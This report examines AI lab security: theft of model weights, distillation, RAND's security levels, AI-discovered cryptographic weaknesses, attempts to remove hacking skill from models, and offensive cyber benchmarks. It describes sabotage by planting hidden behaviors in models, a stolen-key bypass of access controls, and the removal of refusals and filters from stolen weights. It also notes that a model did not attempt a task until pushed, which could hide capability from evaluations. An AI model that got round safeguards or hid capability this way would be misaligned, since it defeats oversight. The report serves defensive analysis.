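# AI-Accelerated Attacks on AI Labs and AI-Assisted Lab Defense

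## What do attackers want from an AI lab, and how well protected are the labs?

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Lab security means preventing outsiders and dishonest insiders from stealing or tampering with what these companies have built. It was an ordinary branch of corporate security until the models became valuable enough for governments to want them. By 2026 the strongest models had also become good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the same model can help an attacker break into a lab or help the lab's staff find the flaws first. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on what a lab has that is worth stealing and how hard it is to steal today.

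### What a lab has to lose

Attackers mainly want a lab's model weights, the very large collection of numbers that training adjusts until an AI model does its job well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's consent. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organization RAND, explains that a thief would target them first because they condense nearly everything expensive about AI development (computing power, data and years of accumulated tricks) into a few terabytes. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids those costs but still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure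 the numbers fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

Attackers can also imitate a model through distillation, which is cheaper than stealing the weights and needs no break-in. They send a hosted model many questions, collect the answers and train a rival model on them. The result only approximates the model that a thief would get by stealing the weights. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of distilling its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax alone, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities*.

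Labs also hold know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power a language model needs for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 in one year and 8 in two. On that trend, a rival whose techniques are two years behind would gain as much from stealing all of these insights as from having eight times as many chips.

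Some of what a lab holds is valuable because nobody outside has seen it. By August 2026 Anthropic had built two successors to Claude Mythos 5, which was available by invitation only at the time. Its researchers were making heavy use of the stronger one, under the working name "Model 2", to write software and automate engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Competitors cannot distill a model they cannot query, so an outsider would have to breach Anthropic's defenses to get Model 2. Research results can also be worth stealing on their own. On December 2, 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries at leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects banking and communications. An adversary who obtained those findings could in theory unlock large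 amounts of sensitive data, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

Finally, an intruder might want to sabotage a model rather than steal it. Sabotage gets less attention than theft, perhaps because a stolen model is easier to picture. Someone who can alter training data, training code or the weights could give a model a hidden behavior, and the lab would then deploy the compromised model itself. The damage could spread if the lab uses that model to write code for its next one. In a proposal for AI legislation, Anthropic (2026) includes both theft and malicious modification of weights in its definition of a "critical safety incident".

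### What a stolen copy does to the developer's control

A research-capable model is one that can do a substantial share of the work of AI research, including research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. The developer can restrict who uses the model and for what, hold it back while running more tests, or assign it to alignment work before letting it speed up the design of a stronger successor. These options work only if no one else has a copy of the model.

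Stealing a model's weights lets an attacker avoid the lab's restrictions on its use. Labs limit what users can do with a hosted model through refusals, filters and account checks, many of which are separate programs running alongside the model. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public model Fable 5 has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5, but ships with broader blocking classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses. A thief who copied those weights would have Mythos 5 without any of the classifiers. The copy would keep any refusals that training had built into the weights, but the thief could remove them with further training.

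In a milder incident, Anthropic received a tip in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a hosted model. The key gave them access to several models, including the powerful Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody took any weights. Anthropic could cut the contractors off because the model ran on its own computers, but it couldn't do the same to someone running a stolen copy elsewhere.

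Losing the ability to delay may matter more than losing the filters. Suppose a lab finds worrying behavior in a new research-capable model and decides to spend three months studying it. If another group steals the weights in the first week, the delay achieves much less. The thief can immediately use its copy to develop a successor, without waiting for the study to finish, and the lab, if it knows about the theft, comes under pressure to cut the study short.

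Someone who steals a model's weights saves the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model, and running thousands of copies to do research takes a great many chips. The stolen model will also become outdated unless the thief has the people and hardware to keep improving it. A state that owns data centers can therefore do more with stolen weights than a criminal gang can, and the weights may be the main thing it lacks.

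### How an intrusion runs

Every intrusion starts with a vulnerability, a flaw in software, configuration or procedure that an attacker can use. It might be a bug in an internet-facing program, a storage folder left open, or a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who sounds convincing. An exploit is the working code, or the sequence of steps, that turns the flaw into access. Software makers issue patches to remove flaws, but a patch protects only the systems where it is installed, so attackers keep using old flaws for years. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no patch exists and even a lab that installs every update promptly is exposed.

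An intruder's first foothold, such as an employee's laptop or a forgotten test server, rarely holds what they want. From there, they look for passwords, permissions and further flaws that give access to other machines. This stage can take much longer than the initial entry, and it gives the defender repeated chances to notice the intruder. Security staff call the sequence an attack chain because each step needs its own flaw or stolen credential. A chain of several zero-days is expensive and has historically been a sign of a well-funded government.

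The attacker must next reach the weights. A lab cannot keep them offline, because the servers that answer customers at all hours need them, but it can make them harder to reach. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls, including network segmentation, which divides the company's systems into compartments, and hourly re-authentication for the most privileged accounts. Another control requires two people to approve access to weights, so one stolen account or one bribed engineer should not be enough to get it.

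The intruder then has to get the file out, which is harder because the weights are so large. At one gigabit per second, one terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) takes a little over two hours to transfer. If the lab caps outgoing traffic from the protected zone at one megabit per second, the same terabyte takes about 93 days, and frontier models take up several terabytes. Anthropic's list also includes limits on outgoing bandwidth. A thief can still copy the weights under such a cap, but must either stay hidden for months or find a way around it, for instance by carrying out a disk.

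A lab's attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to get in, including its suppliers and staff. A lab with thousands of employees, several cloud providers and dozens of outside software tools has a very large one.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

*Securing AI Model Weights* also introduced the scale people still use to grade the labs. It draws on interviews with 32 experts: six national security officials, six prominent figures from the security industry, fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. It identifies 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at weights, from these interviews and a review of published attacks. The vectors fall into nine categories: running unauthorized code, misusing existing credentials, undermining the access-control system,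 bypassing the main security system, attacks specific to AI systems, gaining access to data or networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribing and pressuring staff.

An attack vector could make the list if there was evidence of a successful real attack, if most of the experts who commented judged the method new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that were not public. The last criterion lets in some claims that readers cannot check, but it is hard to see how else a public report could cover what intelligence agencies do.

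RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and matched each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5. A lab at a given level can probably stop attackers of the matching class, and weaker ones, from stealing its weights.

| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
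| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | A hundred people of varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources behind them |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades |

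The attack budget rises tenfold or a hundredfold with each row, so a lab "one level short" may be far short of the protection it needs. Even at its full $10 million, an SL4-class operation costs about an eighth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. For the top row, a summary of Anthropic's post on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cites RAND's finding that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will require help from the national security community.

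An SL rating is a structured judgment about which attackers would probably fail, and nobody has tested it by having a thousand-person intelligence operation attack a lab. RAND describes the attacker classes as thresholds along a continuum. Its estimates of what each class can do are rounded averages of expert opinion. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and they sometimes disagreed sharply. The scale also covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. RAND considered the sabotage of models important but out of scope, so a lab could in principle score well and still be easy to sabotage.

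The harder problem is that RAND's 2024 table measures attackers by people, months and dollars. If a capable model lets a group of ten do in a month what once took a hundred specialists a year, a lab with unchanged defenses will stop fewer attackers than its level suggests. If the lab has the same AI help, the defenses in each benchmark might hold for longer or cost less. Either way, a rating from before such models existed can't be assumed to still apply.

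### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

In 2026 RAND extended the framework to algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors and define five insight security levels against the same five classes of attacker. They do not tell labs which level to choose. Their framework answers a conditional question: if a lab wants to protect a certain insight from a certain class of attacker, what would that probably take? Since the insight levels build on weight security, a lab needs a suitable level of protection for its weights first and then adds further measures. (Stolen weights can themselves reveal some of the tricks that went into them.)

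Most of the added difficulty of protecting insights comes from their small size and the many places they can be found. Sending a terabyte over a one-megabit-per-second connection takes 93 days, while sending a page of notes describing a new training method takes a twenty-fifth of a second. Attackers can also get insights without using a connection, because they are in researchers' heads, in code on their laptops, on screens that a visitor can read and in conversations at conferences. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence and other non-cyber routes as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. For example, an employee who talks too freely at a party can give away a valuable idea to someone with no technical skill.

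The main remedy in the 2026 framework is compartmentalization, which means that fewer people know the whole of any important idea and fewer machines store it. At the third insight level, this resembles familiar corporate practice, with formal data classification and a program for detecting insider threats. The fourth and fifth levels involve isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

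Labs do not seem to compartmentalize their information at present. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, an incident that *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists among the industry's lapses. In October 2026 red teamers, who attack a system to expose its weaknesses, reached Anthropic's Slack, the chat service its staff use, through flaws in third-party software. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called it the scariest hack of that period and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both build mainly on Slack. A chat archive is close to the opposite of a compartment because it gathers half-finished ideas from the whole company in one searchable place, on another company's software.

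### Where the labs stand

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Faisal. A lab at that level can hold off criminal syndicates but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers. Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the paper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this leaves them far short of what a capable state such as China would require. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) repeats the rating from the same article, so the two accounts count as one piece of evidence. Reuters could not independently verify the rating, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to its request for comment.

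Anthropic disputed how the article characterized the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable complaint about precision, since an outside reviewer can miss both good and bad controls and probably can't distinguish "at" SL3 from "just below" it. The complaint does much less to rebut the larger claim, because Anthropic had already conceded it.

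The appendix on weight security in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says the company's current standard, ASL-3, should stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or states with chains of new zero-days. Anthropic says no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar of stopping those attackers, and that it is investing heavily to reach it.

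Anthropic's standard now excludes more insiders than it first did. Originally it left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders as well as crime syndicates, so Anthropic is aiming at most of SL3 but not all of it. That fits the "at or just below" rating fairly well, though the comparison is loose because the rating estimates what a company would stop in practice rather than what it tries to stop.

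Anthropic also expects security to get harder. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company reasons that new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers with uneven security, which enlarges the attack surface, and that models are improving faster than defenses are maturing. The company's stricter customer checks and defenses against distillation also make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive, because they make it harder to get at a model's abilities by posing as a customer. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the ten listed controls would hold up, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them and did not identify which six. Its published roadmap includes a goal of launching "moonshot" projects to reach unprecedented levels of security, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company describes its roadmap goals as "no hard commitments".

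Google DeepMind's security is harder to assess, because the ratings that Faisal describes cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's remark that no frontier developer can stop the strongest attackers would apply to Google DeepMind too, but Anthropic is a competitor and does not run Google's systems. In June 2024 Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises US federal agencies, told The Washington Times (2024) that it had met insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs, and had come across assessments of security issues that were "totally untethered to reality". To protect its sources, Gladstone would not say which labs had which problems.

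## Why do the skills that help with research also help with hacking?

Labs build models to write software, run experiments and prove theorems. These models have also turned out good at breaking into computers, largely because research and hacking involve many of the same tasks.

### Where the two jobs overlap

Debugging a training run and hunting for a software vulnerability involve nearly the same work. When a model's errors fall for two days and then start to climb, an engineer reads through a large body of code, most of it by other people, and guesses at a cause. They design a small test that would come out differently if the guess were right, run it with debuggers and scripts, and start again if the guess fails. Someone hunting for a vulnerability in a file-sharing program also reads unfamiliar code. They guess that the program trusts some input it ought to check, try an input that would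 expose the mistake, and move on to another guess if nothing happens. Either job can take days, and the person or model doing it has to remember what has already failed.

The two jobs differ more outside their shared skills. An intruder has to avoid notice, navigate an unfamiliar network with little information, and sometimes trick people. Debugging a training run teaches none of these skills. A researcher has to choose a problem worth solving and judge whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one. An alignment researcher may also spend months working out what would count as success, such as what evidence would distinguish an honest model from one that is good at seeming honest, whereas an intruder usually knows the goal is a particular file or password.

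### Why hacking skill may mature first

Labs teach models many skills through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. Hacking suits this method because an exploit either works or fails. In one common exercise, the trainer hides a secret string on a practice machine, and a short program checks whether the model has retrieved it.

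An example shows how much a reliable grader helps. Suppose a model succeeds at a hard task once in every 1,000 attempts. If the grader wrongly accepts one failure in a million, about 99.9% of the attempts it rewards are real successes. If it wrongly accepts one failure in 100, as a tired human reader might, only about 9% are real successes, and training mostly teaches the model to produce failures that look convincing.

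Automatic checks also help after training. If a model has a 1% chance of producing a working exploit on each try, 300 independent tries give a 95% chance of at least one that works, and a program can test them all to find it. If the same model writes 300 theories of why a safety technique failed, a person has to read them to judge which are right.

Some alignment research has good checks. For example, a researcher can plant a fault in a model and count how often a monitoring tool catches it. But no program can test whether a training method will keep a much stronger future model honest, and a wrong answer to that question might look fine for years. Hacking can't be checked perfectly either. An attacker can test an exploit on a private copy of the target's software as often as they like, but on a live network each failure may alert the defenders.

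In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a similar pattern across AI as a whole, with a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, labs could face very capable AI-assisted hackers for a long time before they get comparable help with the vaguer parts of alignment.

The best evidence against a long delay comes from *TasteVal* (October 2026), in which Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models choose experiments. They gave Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a pool of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about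 every three months since December 2025, which would put them level with the best experts around the middle of 2026.

Choosing experiments is the sort of judgment that should lag, according to the checkable-task argument, so this is a problem for the strong version of the argument and a smaller one for the weak version. Jaffe and Sherburn could compare efficiency only because they had a way to measure progress on each task, and the hardest alignment questions lack one. Models will probably still get good at hacking before they get good at research, but for the parts of research that someone can score, the gap may be months rather than years. By the time a model is good enough at research to be worth stealing, it will probably be good at hacking too.

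### Code-breaking as research

In cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret and proving who sent it, researchers often do the same work as attackers. Cryptographers can seldom prove that a system is secure, so they publish designs and invite their colleagues to break them. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a joint statement with OpenAI that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". A mathematician who finds a faster way to break a system can publish it as research, and an attacker can use the same method.

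In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that the company's researchers had found on HAWK using the model Claude Mythos Preview. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets the holder of a private key sign a message and anyone with the matching public key confirm who signed it. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team that included Leiden researchers designed HAWK to withstand future quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, was considering it as a standard.

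The Hacker News (2026) reports an estimate that the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a private key for HAWK-256, the weakest version, from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The estimates for the two larger versions fall from 2^150 to 2^108 and from 2^288 to 2^182, which is still far too much work to be practical. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, Anthropic had shown them the attack in June, so they'd had time to check the mathematics.

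Developing and verifying the attack took Mythos Preview about 60 hours and $100,000 of usage. People mostly managed the project and checked computations rather than contributing expertise in cryptography, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). On RAND's scale, $100,000 is a tenth of a cybercrime syndicate's budget. A syndicate could have paid for this work, but in July it would also have needed access to a model that Anthropic offered only to selected organizations.

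The researcher did have to push the model to try. Willison (2026) quotes the prompts Anthropic published, in which the researcher complains that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The model evidently had the ability before it was pushed to use it, so a test that stops early could miss skills of this kind.

HAWK also shows how much checkability matters within cryptography. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. Anthropic's other July result was harder to check. It was a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Green notes that a machine-checked proof can help with such a claim, but that experts often still have to confirm that the theorem means what its author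 thinks.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results that an internal Claude model produced on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattice problems underlie NIST's new standards for exchanging keys (ML-KEM) and signing data (ML-DSA). Both standards are post-quantum, meaning they should resist attacks by quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some lattices with extra algebraic structure, the type these standards use. If the number of components in the structure stays fixed, the running time grows roughly as n^(log n), where n is the size of each component. Leaving constants aside, increasing n from 256 to 1,024 raises the running time from 2^64 to 2^100 steps, whereas exponential growth of 2^n would raise it from 2^256 to 2^1,024.

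The constants are enormous. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers who saw the work before publication, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. The standards also gain strength by adding components while n stays at 256, so the new algorithm's advantage at large n does not directly apply to them. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

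CIRG expected someone to improve the attack soon. It recommended that organizations keep moving to the new standards, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also advised them to combine schemes based on different mathematics and to make each scheme easy to replace. Some of the other findings helped defenders by strengthening the theoretical case for lattices without the extra structure.

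CIRG also mentions another recent line of attack on structured lattices that runs on ordinary computers and builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis is a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic puzzles, and it has no obvious connection to encryption. A lab that wanted its model to do mathematics but not code-breaking would struggle to decide which mathematics to rule out.

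### The findings nobody has published

The National Security Agency (NSA) issued its December 2 warning about encryption after American AI companies disclosed their discoveries to the government. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

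Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure a large share of internet connections, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security writer Bruce Schneier heard something similar about one such curve from a source he considers reliable. Schneier added that cryptographers may call an algorithm "broken" if an attack takes less work than the algorithm's promised strength implies, even if the attack is still impractical. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so an algorithm's absence from the approved list does not imply that it is insecure.

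The inference about elliptic curves is plausible but unconfirmed. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the guidance tells operators to remove certain methods but never describes those methods as broken or weakened. According to the guidance, operators who cannot switch yet may be able to rely temporarily on older methods with longer keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA.

The joint statement leaves open whether the two companies found the same flaw. If they did, a third group with a comparable model could probably find it too, and keeping the method secret would help only for a limited time. The NSA seems to want that time anyway. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. The agency is also considering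 requiring security clearances for such research and a right to see significant findings first. Anthropic and OpenAI's statement doesn't mention a pause, and it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### What weaker cryptography would mean for a lab

A lab uses public-key cryptography, which includes RSA and elliptic-curve methods, for at least three security purposes. One is to set up encrypted connections between offices, data centers and cloud providers. An eavesdropper who records that traffic today could read it once an attack on the key exchange becomes practical. Moving to new algorithms protects only traffic sent after the change. Research discussions are much smaller than model weights, so they are easier to capture this way.

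Engineers often log in remotely by proving that they hold a private key. If an attacker could calculate that key from the matching public key, they could log in as the engineer without stealing a password or a laptop. The rule that two people must approve access to weights would also give much less protection if each approval depended on such a key, because the attacker could impersonate both people.

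Lab servers also accept a software update if it carries a valid signature from its maker, so someone who could forge signatures might pass off a tampered program as genuine, though they would still need a way to deliver it. Signatures and logins are safe again once the lab replaces the vulnerable algorithm and stops accepting the old keys, but this doesn't protect traffic that was already recorded.

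These consequences would follow from a practical attack on the algorithms a lab uses, and officials do not say that one exists. The NSA and its partner agencies said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. British officials also saw no immediate threat (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Experts said there is no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). However, the agencies' wording is compatible with an attack so expensive that a state would use it only on a few valuable targets, which could include an AI lab.

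Anthropic and OpenAI are acting as if the risk is serious but not so urgent that days matter. They had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography "several years out" but now aim to do so in the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. By comparison, a June 2026 presidential order set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for high-value systems, according to Matishak and Martin. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration costs more and can take important systems down.

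### Can a lab train the hacking skill out?

Labs give somewhat different accounts of how much they deliberately trained their models to hack. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it had not explicitly trained the model to hack and that the ability had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In February, OpenAI had described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it had directly trained to find software vulnerabilities. By September, OpenAI's broadly capable model Astra had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), and OpenAI planned to limit Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first.

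OpenAI's account somewhat supports the idea that labs can separate the skills. If deliberate training adds to hacking ability, a lab can leave that training out of a model meant for research. It might also withhold the relevant data, an approach that has worked fairly well in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models knew much less about the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text.

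Hacking skill is probably harder to filter out than dangerous biology knowledge, because it depends less on rare facts and more on the debugging skill that makes a model useful. Even in biology, the filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A model with web access could look up published hacking techniques and use them in the same way.

Labs can also try to remove knowledge from a model after training, which researchers call unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, applied unlearning to a small open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. Its score on multiple-choice questions about offensive cybersecurity fell from 44% to 28%, where guessing would give 25%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only one point. But the model also lost introductory knowledge of computer security, which a defender would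 need. Answering quiz questions is also very different from breaking into a network, so the result shows more about removing facts than about removing skill.

Unlearning also does little to prevent misuse of a stolen model. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) took models that had undergone the same treatment, trained them further on ten unrelated examples, and recovered most of the hazardous abilities. Someone who has copied the weights can do this without the lab's help, which customers of a hosted model usually need.

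Anthropic has tried something similar on a frontier model. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with ways to selectively reduce the model's cyber abilities. Opus 4.7 was weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the experiment.

A lab could probably make a research model worse at the parts of hacking that research doesn't use, such as evading detection, by leaving out the training exercises that teach them. It looks much harder to remove the model's ability to find flaws in code without damaging its ability to write and fix code. The lab would also want a model that can still hack, to test its own defenses, and a thief could steal that one instead.

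## How good are AI models at attacking networks in controlled tests?

Since a lab probably can't remove the hacking skill from a model that can do research, it needs to know how skilled the model is. Researchers measure this with tests that range from short puzzles to attacks on simulated company networks. They usually switch off the model's safeguards first, so the scores reflect what the lab's own staff, or someone with a stolen copy, could do with the model. An ordinary customer would get much less help.

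### Puzzles

In capture-the-flag puzzles (CTFs), which come from hacking contests, a model has to retrieve a secret string, the "flag", from a practice machine. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of 96 short tasks in this style. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest would suit a data analyst with no security background, and the hardest typically require ten or more years of experience. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

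The AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses these tasks to track how fast models are improving. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by so much that the method stopped working. The suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

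Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges leave out most of what makes a real intrusion hard. Solvers know that every puzzle has a solution, and their work ends when they find the flag. But CTFs are good for comparing people with AI models, because both can attempt the same puzzles.

RAND made that comparison. It first gave novices and more technical users eight hours to solve a set of CTF puzzles with the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder puzzles. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested the same puzzles with Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands and write files on its own. Using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple prompts that contained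 no real security knowledge and mostly stepped in only when a process hung.

No novices took part in the second test, so the claim about novices is an inference, though not a big one if the user only has to install a program and ask. Both the models and the way of using them also changed, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The direct danger to a lab is limited, because amateurs are the bottom class on RAND's scale and a company near SL3 should stop them, though its small suppliers may not. Sperisen and colleagues think unskilled people may already be able to break into many unpatched systems.

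### Known flaws and working exploits

Two larger benchmarks use real flaws from published software. CyberGym contains 1,507 of them, all since fixed. The model reads a description of a flaw and writes an input that makes the program crash. The attempt counts only if the same input does not crash the patched version, which is a check that the model hit the right flaw. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, considers CyberGym essentially used up. About 5% of its descriptions are too vague to follow, and frontier models can cause a crash of some kind in at least 95% of cases, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026)

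Making a program crash is still far from gaining access, and *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests the step in between. The benchmark has 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The model starts with the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to make the target run unauthorized code and prove this by retrieving a protected flag. A second AI system then reads the record of the attempt to check that the model used the assigned flaw.

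With the target's standard defenses off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and the slightly older GPT-5.4 on 54. No other model succeeded on more than 15. The 157 successes are 17% of the benchmark, but some of the flaws cannot give an attacker this kind of control. The benchmark's creators told Epoch that 60% to 70% of them probably can, which would mean Mythos Preview succeeded on roughly 27% of the achievable tasks.

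A successful run by GPT-5.5 took about 50 minutes and cost $23 on average. An attacker also pays for failed runs. At an average of $34.55 per task, the full benchmark cost about $31,000, or $259 per working exploit. At that rate, the $10,000 budget of RAND's "professional opportunist" would buy about 39 exploits, though all for flaws the software's makers already know about.

Those prices apply only when the safeguards are off. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's normal filters and used their standard prompt, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5, 88% of them before the model took any action. Effective filters also make stolen weights more valuable, because the weights come without them.

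### Finding new flaws

An attacker who wants a zero-day must find the flaw as well as exploit it, and the evidence on this is harder to interpret. Epoch combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them about exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had said the two models were equally good. Epoch traced part of the disagreement to some testers' use of an early version of Mythos Preview.

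Epoch found no benchmark for discovering software flaws that was hard enough to measure further improvement, so it looked at what happened when companies started using the model. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving companies up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with that much extra searching.

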